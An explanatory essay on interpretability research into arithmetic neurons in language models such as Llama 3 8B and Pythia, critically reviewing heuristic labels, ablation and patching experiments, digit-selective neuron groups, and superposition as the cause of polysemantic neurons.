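With operands from 0 to 300, 45,451 subtractions have a non-negative result, and 4,216 of those have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron gets the label for this range if at least 2,530 (60%) of its top 4,216 prompts have results in it. A random ranking would give an overlap of about 9%, so 60% is strong evidence of a preference for the range.

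The same threshold is much easier for a broad heuristic to pass. One possible range is results from 0 to 100, which covers 56% of these subtractions. A random ranking would already reach an overlap of 56%, so a neuron with only a slight preference for small results could pass the 0.6 threshold. The researchers chose 0.6 by manually estimating the numbers of false and missed matches, because the true labels are unknown.

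With this procedure, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest. The 91% is less impressive because each neuron had many chances to match. The procedure tried intervals of several lengths, eleven divisors with all their remainders, and many digit patterns. To interpret the figure properly, one would want to know how many neurons with no effect on arithmetic also match a heuristic.

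A label can also be the closest description available without being the best one. Neuron 1647 of layer 29 matched "the result is divisible by 8" for subtraction, but the ten numbers it promotes most, which include 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16. If the neuron promoted all multiples of 8 equally, all ten would be divisible by 16 only about once in a thousand times. Nikankin and colleagues had excluded divisors of 16 and above because no neuron matched them, so the neuron may fire on multiples of 8 in general while its value vector mainly promotes multiples of 16, which the label misses.

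### Neurons for one operator

The important neurons differ between operators. When two operators' sets are combined, an average of 54% of the neurons are in both. Since each set contains 3,200 neurons, the two share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. On average, then, at most about 30% of an operator's neurons can be missing from all three other sets. Nikankin and colleagues put the share unique to each operator at roughly 45%, but that figure is based on pairs of operators, where 46% of the combined neurons are in only one of the two sets.

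Neurons in the subtraction set also do not detect minus signs. A minus-sign detector would fire on every subtraction, but neuron 12439 fires on subtractions with certain results. It fires at the equals sign, after an attention head has brought information about the operator there. Calling it selective for the minus sign would require comparing its activations on minus signs, hyphens and other tokens in ordinary text, as in the tests of LaTeX neurons.

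A neuron may even belong to a single operator's set without responding to the operator. The sets contain the top 200 neurons in each layer, so a neuron that ranks 190th for subtraction and 210th for addition counts as specific to subtraction. The operators also produce different answers. Of the roughly 90,000 divisions with operands up to 300, only 32 have a result between 150 and 180, and 31 of those are divisions by 1 (the other is 300 ÷ 2). A neuron that promoted those results after every operator would therefore be very unlikely to rank as important for division.

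### Removing the neurons

The activation plots show which inputs activate the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the model relies on the heuristics.

In the first experiment, they took one heuristic at a time, such as "the first operand is even", and set all the neurons with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points from an average of 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts. This comparison matters more than the size of the drop, because if the ablation had simply damaged the model, accuracy should have fallen equally on both groups.

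The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons fire on only part of the prompts that fit their label, so ablating them doesn't affect the rest of those prompts. The model also uses several unrelated heuristics on each prompt, so when one is removed, the others still favour the right answer. In the simplified example, removing the neurons for numbers that end in 8 would tie 158 with the nine other numbers that meet the remaining two conditions, and any fourth heuristic might break the tie.

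The second experiment used the prompt to choose which neurons to ablate. For "226 - 68 =", for example, the researchers listed the heuristics that the operands and the result satisfy, ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics, and checked whether the model still answered 158. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that the prompt didn't satisfy. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the effect was clearer in the two Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. This is good evidence that the labels are informative, since the researchers could predict from the labels alone which neurons the model would need for a new prompt.

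### Wrong answers, and the course of training

If the model adds up heuristics to do arithmetic, those heuristics should also explain its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They first suspected that the wrong ones had too few heuristic neurons, but the wrong ones had more on average. They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer on each prompt, and the total was slightly lower for the wrong ones. This result is weak because the sample is small and, however the model works, the correct answer is likely to have received too little support when the model gets a sum wrong. Knowing which neurons failed to fire, and why, would be more informative.

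To see how the heuristics arise, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B, because EleutherAI has released copies of it from throughout its training. They examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At earlier stages, the neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Ablating 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fitted the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

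On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is unlikely to have existed during training. But ablating these neurons would also ruin the answers if the model carried out an algorithm and then used the neurons to pass the result to the output. The experiment shows that the model's answers pass through the neurons, but it doesn't establish what happens before that. Pythia-6.9B is also a poor model for this test because it answers so few subtractions correctly, even at the end of training.

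*Arithmetic in the Wild* interprets similar neurons differently, treating its 28 neurons as parts of one mechanism for addition in base 10 that Llama 3.1 8B reuses for questions about hours, months and weekdays. A neuron that fires whenever the result ends in 8 could be an isolated rule of thumb or part of an organised system for representing the last digit, and a plot of its activations would look the same either way.

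Nikankin and colleagues note that people chose the categories, so the study could only find patterns that a person would think of and recognise in a plot. They also note that each number in the prompts was a single token for all four models, whereas written addition works digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports groups of neurons that each control one digit of the answer. Without further tests, this mechanism is hard to tell apart from digit-pattern heuristics.

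### Neurons that promote one answer

The original LLaMA 7B tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the answer to a one-digit sum is one of only a few possible tokens, and a neuron can promote one of them. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) looked for the neurons behind the answer to "3+5=". They disabled the attention head that mattered most for addition and compared each neuron's contribution to the probability of "8" with and without that head. The largest change was in neuron 3696 of layer 28, whose activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95. Its value vector promotes "8", "eight" and "VIII", along with the words for eight in French, German and Italian.

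This description is much simpler than "results between 150 and 180" and is probably closer to what the neuron does. But it describes an output and doesn't involve addition. The same neuron may well be active when the model is about to state how many legs a spider has. Earlier components may compute the sum, and this neuron may then turn the result into a token.

Yu and Ananiadou then selected the most important neurons for each one-digit addition and subtraction and disabled them. Removing ten neurons reduced accuracy by 68.4%, and removing 99 reduced it by 100%. When they instead kept those 99 and disabled all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, about 165,000, accuracy fell by only 3.9%. They had chosen the neurons separately for each prompt, for raising the probability of the model's answer, so disabling them was bound to reduce accuracy somewhat, but the small number needed is still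 notable.

They also found that these neurons affect one another. For each sum, they disabled only the neuron in the lowest layer among the 99, and the activations of the important neurons fell by 15.8% on average. So when ablating a neuron changes the answer, part of the change may come from neurons in later layers that depend on it. Reading the neuron's value vector through the logit lens shows only its direct effect.

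### From a group of neurons to a single neuron

The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues support the claim that neurons sharing a label, as a group, matter more for prompts that fit the label. They don't show that each neuron in the group has the role the label describes. Suppose that 40 neurons have the label "the result ends in 8" and that ablating all of them lowers accuracy by 29 points. Five of them could account for the entire drop, with the other 35 contributing nothing.

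The patching scores partly close this gap, since the researchers measured them for one neuron at a time. But they kept a fixed 200 neurons in each layer, and only a few per layer had a large effect, so many of the 3,200 could have a small effect or one that appears only on some prompts. A high score also means only that a neuron changes the probabilities of the two answers, and it may not do so in the way its label suggests. For example, a neuron labelled "150 to 180" could score highly mainly because it lowers the probability of 38.

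Overlapping labels add to the problem. Neuron 9208 of layer 31 matched three heuristics: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 in the tens place. Ablating the neurons for any one of these heuristics also removes this neuron from the other two, so the drop in accuracy is partly due to heuristics the experiment was not meant to test.

Naganna and colleagues identified the neurons in Llama 3 8B that were important in all three of their formats, then replaced the activations of either those neurons or all the others in the later layers with averages. Keeping the shared neurons preserved most of the model's arithmetic, while removing them did far more harm than removing the same number of random neurons. As a group, the neurons therefore have much the same role in each format. But when the researchers classified each neuron separately for each format, an average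 of only 30.6% across the operators had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operators.

An exact match is a strict standard for a neuron with several labels, and the sets of types overlapped by 75% on average for any two formats, well beyond chance. Naganna and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the neurons keep their roles. For a claim about one neuron, however, the exact-match figure is the relevant one. If neuron 12439 is "the neuron for results between 150 and 180", that description should still hold when the same subtraction appears as a word problem. For most of the shared neurons, at least part of the description changed.

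## Whether an arithmetic neuron follows the symbols, the digits or the quantity

A label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" describes a neuron in terms of numbers, but a language model receives tokens. A neuron that fires on "7 + 5 =" could be responding to the characters, the digits, the values or the operation, since the prompt contains all of them. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing one feature and keeping the others the same, most often by writing the same sum in another format.

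### Four readings of the same activation

Suppose a neuron fires at the equals sign of "7 + 5 =". If it follows the characters, it fires only when the prompt contains the tokens "7", "+" and "5". If it follows a digit position, it may fire whenever the answer ends in 2. If it follows the value, it fires only when the answer is 12 or close to it, and if it follows the operation, it fires on any addition. The table shows which other prompts should make the neuron fire under each reading.

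| New prompt | Characters | Last digit of answer | Value of answer | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven plus five =" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Ann has 7 pens and buys 5 more. Her total is" | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Python code that contains "7 + 5" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "20 - 8 =" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "40 - 8 =" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "30 + 14 =" | In part | No | No | Yes |

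Changing the format therefore tests only whether the neuron depends on the characters. Python code hardly tests even that, because it keeps all three tokens. Separating the digit, the value and the operation requires changing the numbers or the operator, as in the last three rows. The neuron could also follow a digit or the value of one operand instead of the answer's, and testing that would require further prompts.

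A model may well treat numbers as characters. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that the same digits, such as 911, can be a number or a string depending on context. As a string, 199 is closer to 999, which differs from it in one character, than to 200, which differs in all three. It is much closer to 200 as a quantity. A model trained on ordinary text needs both kinds of similarity.

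Some evidence also suggests that models represent quantity independently of notation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes on the hidden states of the open model Mistral-7B recover the logarithm of a number whether the prompt gives it in decimal or scientific notation. The fit was almost perfect (R² above 0.998), but partly because the probes overfitted to particular prompts. Such a probe uses the whole hidden-state vector, so it can succeed even if no single neuron follows the value.

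### Numerals and number words in GPT-J

In an early test, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J sums in numerals and sums in which the operands and the answer were words such as "two". The late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect was 27.8% with number words, compared with 40.2% with numerals. The number-word share fell to 4.5% when both questions in a pair had the same answer. The late layers therefore contribute information about the result in either notation.

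They then compared lists of the 400 "neurons" in layer 19 that mattered most for each task, using numbers up to 20. The lists for arithmetic with numerals and with number words had 50% of their members in common, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. Each arithmetic list shared about 22% of its members with the list for repeating a number. Each shared only 9% to 10%, no more than chance, with the list for recalling facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

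This result is evidence against these components responding to particular characters, because half of each list is the same even though the two notations share no number tokens in the question or the answer. The low overlap with number repetition also suggests that these components do more than signal that the answer will be a number. The result doesn't show whether they respond to the digit, the value or the operation, since all three stay the same when "2" becomes "two".

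However, these "neurons" are coordinates of the MLP layer's output, and each of the 4,096 coordinates is a sum over all 16,384 hidden units in the layer. Suppose hidden unit A has the value vector (0, 3) and hidden unit B has (0, 2). If numerals activate only A and number words activate only B, both notations change only the second coordinate. The lists of coordinates would then match perfectly, although the notations share no hidden units. The lists can also differ when the notations use the same hidden units, because the units' contributions may cancel in one notation but not in the other.

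The 50% overlap means that the layer writes to some of the same coordinates in both notations, but the hidden units that do the writing may or may not be the same. The overlap does not seem to come from a few coordinates that matter for every task, since the overlap with factual recall does not exceed chance. Stolfo and colleagues add that their comparison ignores the size of each effect, so the coordinate ranked first counts the same as the one ranked 400th.

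### Three formats in three Llama models

In a preprint from July 2026, Naganna and colleagues made a similar comparison with hidden units. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B on symbols, word problems and Python code. All three models can give any answer up to 999 as one token.

The format of a problem greatly affects these models' accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of 2,520 multiplications written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 21%, 73% and 48%. This may be because the model uses different neurons in each format, some of which are better at multiplication, or because it uses the same neurons but does not always activate them correctly.

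Naganna and colleagues first looked for the layer at which the answer appears. Separate probes for each format could predict more than half of the answers from layer 19 onwards in Llama 3 8B, layer 18 in the 3B model and layer 14 in the 1B model. Within each model, the layer was the same for all three formats. Because the probes were separate, the result shows that the answer becomes available at about the same depth across formats, but not that the model represents it in the same way.

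For Llama 3 8B, they searched for important neurons from layer 16 onwards at the last token. They ranked the neurons in two stages:

1. They estimated the effect of patching each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the effect score with respect to that activation. If patching would move the activation from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3. They kept the 2,000 neurons with the highest scores in each layer, favouring those with large and consistent effects.
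2. They patched each of these neurons in turn, measured the real effect on the answer's probability, and kept the top 200 per layer.

With the first stage, the search takes much less computation, but this stage can miss neurons, and the second stage cannot recover them. If the slope is nearly zero at the current activation, the estimate is close to zero even when a larger change would matter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes this weakness.

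Naganna and colleagues then measured the overlap between formats by dividing the number of neurons on all three lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was highest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it declined as the lists grew longer. They conclude that the three formats share a small core of neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. The decline might also reflect noise, since neurons with tiny effects are hard to rank reliably. Comparing two lists made from different prompts in the same format would show how much of the decline comes from noise.

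The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the three formats shared 784 neurons. If each list contained 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, that is about a quarter of each list, while three random lists of that size would share fewer than one neuron on average.

The ablations of the shared neurons described earlier also indicate roughly how many the model needs. When the researchers kept only these neurons in the later MLP layers, about 100 to 500 per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction. Faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. When they removed only the shared neurons, faithfulness dropped quickly.

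These tests are good evidence that the characters alone do not determine which late neurons matter, but they cover only part of how the model does arithmetic. They left the attention heads and earlier MLP layers intact, so those components could still identify "buys 5 more" as addition and pass this on. The researchers also selected the neurons using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. Their division prompts had few distinct answers (about 96 in symbols and just over 160 in each of the other formats), so they advise caution about the division results.

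The labels for the shared neurons suggest that many of them follow the answer. For addition in Llama 3 8B, there were 808 matches to digit patterns in the result when the problems were written in symbols, 800 in code and 758 as word problems. These must be counts of labels, since the group contains only 784 neurons. Matches to ranges of a single operand varied more, at 167, 96 and 175 in the same order. One would expect this if the formats present the operands differently but require the same answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, even the matches to digit patterns in the result varied considerably, at 124, 160 and 87.

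### Repairing a wrong answer

To find out why a model fails in one format, Naganna and colleagues transferred activations between formats. They looked for pairs of operands that the model handled correctly in code or as a word problem but not in symbols. They then reran the symbolic prompt with the shared neurons set to their activations from the successful run, changing nothing else. They tested up to 600 such pairs in each direction of transfer.

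Transferring the activations of about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems. When they came from code, the figure was less consistent and declined as the researchers included more neurons. Transferring the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost no errors.

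The researchers also defined a mismatched control, which takes its activations from a prompt with different operands, but their written results give figures only for the matched operands and the random neurons. This control matters because in the matched case the successful run has already produced the right answer, so transferring its late activations may just copy that answer.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), Cheng, Cao and colleagues transferred hidden states between word problems in Llama 3 8B. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working.) They took the state at the last token of a problem equivalent to 5 + 3 and inserted it while the model was processing one equivalent to 11 − 7. When they did this at layer 18, the model answered 8 instead of 4. By that layer, the transferred state already determined the answer,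 whatever the second problem asked for.

They transferred the whole hidden state at one layer, whereas Naganna and colleagues transferred selected neurons in many layers. But those neurons are in the part of the model where the answer appears, so the same explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the 97% figure shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in either format. This is still evidence that the neurons don't follow the characters. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original error, because an earlier layer might have passed on the wrong operands, and transferring the right answer later would hide that fault.

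A mismatched test would be more informative if it recorded which answers the model gives. Suppose the successful run is on 31 + 45 and the failed run is on 20 + 13. If transferring activations from the successful run to the failed one produces 76, the neurons carry the successful run's answer. If it produces 33, they have somehow improved the failed run's calculation.

### The operation appears earlier

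The same word-problem study provides the best evidence for neurons or other components that follow the operation. When Cheng and colleagues transferred the hidden state at layer 13 or 14 instead of layer 18, the probability of the answer 18 rose. This is the answer to 11 + 7, which combines the operation from the first problem with the numbers from the second. From layer 15, the first problem's numbers began to transfer as well.

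The transfer also worked when the first problem contained no numbers. In one version, it described x − y and the second problem described 5 + 3. Moving the middle-layer hidden state from the first problem to the second shifted the model towards 2, the answer to 5 − 3. The effect was nearly the same whether the two stories had similar wording or came from randomly chosen templates. In these layers, Llama 3 8B seems to represent subtraction separately from both the characters and the quantities.

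These results describe whole hidden states at particular layers, so they don't identify a subtraction neuron, but they do suggest where to look for one. The searches for arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B mostly begin at layer 16, after the operation has reached the last token. They would therefore tend to find neurons that respond to the operands and the answer, and could easily miss one that follows the operation itself.

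### Changing one digit of the answer

*Modular Arithmetic*, from August 2025, tests the digit reading directly. The study covers addition and subtraction with three-digit operands and results. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to one digit position at a time. In "347 + 231 =", for instance, the units digits are 7 and 1, so they put this prompt in the same class as "217 + 651 =". For each neuron, they calculated a Fisher score, which compares how far the activation varies between classes with how far it varies within them:

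F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c s_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts in class c, μ_c is the neuron's average activation on them, s_c² is the variance of its activation within the class, and μ is its average on all prompts. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0 and 2 in one class and 2 and 4 in another. The class averages are 1 and 3, and the overall average is 2. The numerator and the denominator are both 4, so F is 1, and the digits at that position account for half of the variation in the neuron's activation. If F were 0.5, they would account for a third.

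The researchers put neurons into groups for the units, tens and hundreds by choosing a minimum score between 0.4 and 1.0. The scores measure only selectivity, so to test whether a group affects the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of all its neurons with those from another prompt.

In their example, Llama 3 8B normally answers 578 to "347 + 231 =". When the units group received its activations from a second prompt, "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773, the model answered 573. It kept the first two digits of its original answer and took the last digit from the other answer. This is hard to explain if those neurons follow the value of the whole answer, since 573 is neither 578 nor 773 and does not lie between them.

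In the main tests, the two prompts in each pair shared one operand, and none of the sums required a carry. The table shows how often the most likely answer changed to the intended mix of digits when the second operand differed.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
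| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The figures use the minimum score that worked best for each group, so they may be slightly optimistic. Even so, many swaps failed. When the researchers swapped the units group for addition in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, while the intended answer gained only 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18. The remaining 30 points or so must have gone to answers that weren't mixtures of the two, so the swap often disrupted the calculation as well as changing a digit.

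The groups are also very large, with about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of the three groups for addition. The study therefore supports a claim about thousands of neurons together. The evidence is strong because of which digit changes when a group is swapped. Swapping a large arbitrary set of neurons would be more likely to bring across the whole second answer or produce nonsense.

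A second experiment tested whether the units group also conveys the carry. The researchers replaced the group's activations for "347 + 231 =" with those from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 carries 1 to the tens. If the group conveyed the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. Instead, the probability rose most for 572, which has the new last digit but no carry. The researchers infer that other components probably handle carries.

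They also plotted the activations of some of the highest-scoring neurons. In Llama 3 8B, neuron 136 of layer 19, from the units group, fired when the result was even. Neuron 2705 of layer 23, from the hundreds group, fired when the result was between 900 and 999. Three-digit sums in that range are exactly those with a hundreds digit of 9, so "large result" and "starts with 9" describe the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many of the heuristics found by Nikankin and colleagues are parts of a system for handling digits.

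That explanation fits some heuristics better than others. Results from 150 to 180 share a hundreds digit but have several different tens digits, so a neuron that fires on exactly this range would have to follow the approximate value or a combination of digits.

### How the tokenizer changes what a neuron has to do

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 treat "347" as one token, so they can only have learned to separate its digits in training. This makes the digit result more surprising than it would be in a model that treats each digit as a separate token. In such a model, a neuron that responds to a 7 in the units place might only be responding to the character "7" at a certain point in the prompt.

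The tokenizer also determines what the model has to predict next. At the equals sign of "7 + 5 =", Llama 3 has to produce "12" in one step. A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce only "1" at that point, so a neuron that promotes answers ending in 2 would not be useful yet.

*Modular Arithmetic* found a difference of this kind in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. With three-digit sums, there was no group of neurons for the units digit at the equals sign. The hundreds group contained 70 to 90% of the neurons per layer from layer 28 onwards. The tens group was large only from layers 28 to 31, perhaps because the model had to work out whether there was a carry. Swapping in the hundreds group from another sum raised the probability of that sum's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. The researchers call this test somewhat trivial,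 because swapping most of the neurons in a layer replaces nearly everything the layer does.

The neuron from the original LLaMA 7B that promotes "8", "eight" and "VIII" has a value vector that clearly isn't limited to one way of writing the number. But in a single-digit answer the digit and the value are the same, so we can't tell whether the neuron would also promote 8 as the last digit of 158. A sum with a multi-digit answer would distinguish the digit from the value, though the model would then have to produce the 8 at a later token.

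### What a shared list leaves open about one neuron

These results mostly count against the idea that late arithmetic neurons depend only on characters, but they don't support a single alternative. In Llama 3 8B, the middle layers represent the operation, and later layers show evidence of both groups of neurons that control single digits and neurons that respond to ranges of values. Neurons in the same layer may well follow different things, so each has to be examined separately.

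The overlap between two lists can't answer this question. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared the sets of attention heads and whole MLP layers that the model needs for different tasks. The set for naming a country's capital and the set for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had an overlap of 0.58, on the same kind of measure that Naganna and colleagues used. The category set preserved 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals set preserved only 20% of its performance on categories. The overlap figure doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't show whether the components missing from a set are the important ones.

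In that study, the overlap between two tasks' sets correlated strongly (0.86) with how well one task's set worked on the other. Overlap was high among three tasks in which the model had to produce a larger number in a year, a price or a sequence, and each of their sets worked well on the other two tasks. Overlap is harder to interpret when it is moderate, as it is for the lists of arithmetic neurons.

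The measured overlap between operators also depends on how neurons are ranked. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3 8B by their effect on the answer and found that two operators typically share about 70% of their important neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* ranked neurons in the same model by Fisher score, and only 9 to 20% of the top 100 per layer for addition were also in the top 100 for subtraction, depending on the digit. A neuron can affect both operations without being among the most selective for the digits in either.

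Even when a group passes the keep-only and knockout tests in two formats, its members may behave differently in each. A neuron directly promotes the same tokens in every format, but what makes it fire can change. Suppose a neuron promotes numbers ending in 8. In symbolic sums it fires only when the answer ends in 8, but in word problems it fires whenever the answer is above 100, and other neurons correct the resulting errors. It could rank highly on both lists, and the model could depend on it in both formats, but "fires when the answer ends in 8" would be a correct description only for symbolic sums.

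The labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned suggest that this happens in practice. Exact matches across the three formats were even rarer in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, than in Llama 3 8B. For subtraction, only 7.9% of the smaller model's shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, though shuffling the labels at random gave just 1.4%. Some mismatches may come from neurons that narrowly pass the labelling threshold in one format and narrowly miss it in another.

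A good way to find out what a neuron follows is to compare its activations on the same arithmetic problems in different formats, and then change the numbers. For example, neuron 12439 of layer 24 in Llama 3 8B activates for results from 150 to 180. If it follows the approximate value, it should not activate on subtractions with results between 350 and 380. If it activates on those too, it probably follows the tens digit.

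## Why one neuron can serve several unrelated features

Many neurons follow more than one thing, although asking whether a neuron follows a character, a digit, a value or an operation assumes that it follows only one. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 1981 work by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity.

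"Unrelated" is a loose term. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons faceted rather than polysemantic, because all three are cutlery. They would use "polysemantic" for a neuron that fires for things with no obvious connection, such as dice and poetry, though they admit that the distinction is subjective. In mathematical text, a neuron that fires on fractions and division signs could be a neuron for division, but one that fires on fractions and French surnames has no such simple description.

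The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some features have to share.

### How three features fit into two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress the values of five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU as the last step. They made some features more important by counting errors on them more heavily, and they varied sparsity, which is how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five,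 arranged as a pentagon.

The simplest case to work through by hand has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −1/2. To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

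| Features present | Stored vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the readouts for B and C should be 0 but are −½. This error is called interference, and the ReLU removes it because it is negative. When A and B are both present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel and every readout is 0, as if none were present.

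The arrangement therefore fails only when features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each appears in half of inputs, that figure rises to 50%, and the network would do better to represent two features properly and drop the third.

Rarer features interfere with each other even less when they share a neuron. If each feature is present 1% of the time instead of 5%, the network gains about a fifth as much from representing it, but the features coincide about 24 times less often. Gurnee and colleagues make the general argument that the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to its frequency, while how often two independent features coincide depends on the square of that frequency.

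The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, A and B, share a single dimension. A adds 1 to the stored number and B subtracts 1. A ReLU on that number recovers A, and a ReLU on its negative recovers B, unless both are present. As the features get rarer, the remaining error becomes negligible. Without a nonlinearity, even the best readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features are.

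With more features, some of the interference becomes positive. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone lets through. A negative bias that subtracts 0.31 from every readout before the ReLU removes this interference, and larger weights restore the lost strength. Gurnee and colleagues show that this works for any number of features in two dimensions, as long as no two are ever present together. Spaces with many dimensions have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

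In these toy networks, the shared space only stores features, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Neurons help compute features, and Gurnee and colleagues note that sharing is less well understood in neurons because the nonlinearities add interference of their own. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that computes absolute values in superposition, so some computation of this kind is possible, but they say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

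### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the Pythia models using 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, including "prime factors", "second derivative" and "social security". A tokenizer splits each phrase into at least two tokens, so the model has to combine them to recognize the phrase. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short extracts that ended in it and 8,000 that ended in a word pair containing only one of its words, such as "prime minister" or "risk factors" for "prime factors". They then recorded activations at the last token.

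On these extracts, many individual neurons distinguished the phrase from the alternatives almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 of layer 1 in Pythia-70M, for example, fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

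"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports three neurons in the same early layer that fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words appears. Each neuron also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. The paper gives similar examples for all 21 phrases from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B.

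Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 3 on "social security" and 5 on one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. No single neuron can identify "social security", because each has a higher activation on its other phrase. But their activations sum to 9 on "social security" and only 5 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 7 on the sum identifies "social security". Each neuron can also help detect other phrases as part of other groups of neurons.

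Two-word phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one can end at any given token, so even common phrases never coincide. A phrase is also either present or absent, so a later layer only has to distinguish a strong signal from a weak one. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a feature with many values, such as an object's height, is harder to store this way because a small true value looks the same as interference from another feature.

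They also looked for signs of superposition in the models' weights. Their worked example, which places features on a circle, requires large input weights and negative biases. In all seven Pythia models, this pattern was much more marked in the early layers. They suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses considerably more superposition than the rest, but acknowledge that something else could produce the same pattern.

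### What this means for a "fraction" or "plus sign" neuron

Suppose a model detects fractions in the same way, with a few neurons that each fire for other things too. A researcher who tests one of them on fractions will find that it fires, and the label "fraction" will be correct but incomplete. This neuron's activation alone wouldn't be enough for later layers to distinguish a fraction from the other things it fires for. Ablating the neuron would weaken the fraction signal without removing it, and would also worsen the model's predictions on unrelated text, which the researcher might not think to check.

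Existing studies of notation could easily miss a neuron's unrelated features. A neuron that fires on fractions and on a piece of a German word would look like a pure fraction neuron on the LaTeX data, which came entirely from arXiv papers, few of which are in German. Studies of arithmetic neurons use even narrower data, with prompts that contain little except sums. Neuron 12439 of layer 24 in Llama 3 8B may respond to results between 150 and 180 and also to something unrelated to arithmetic.

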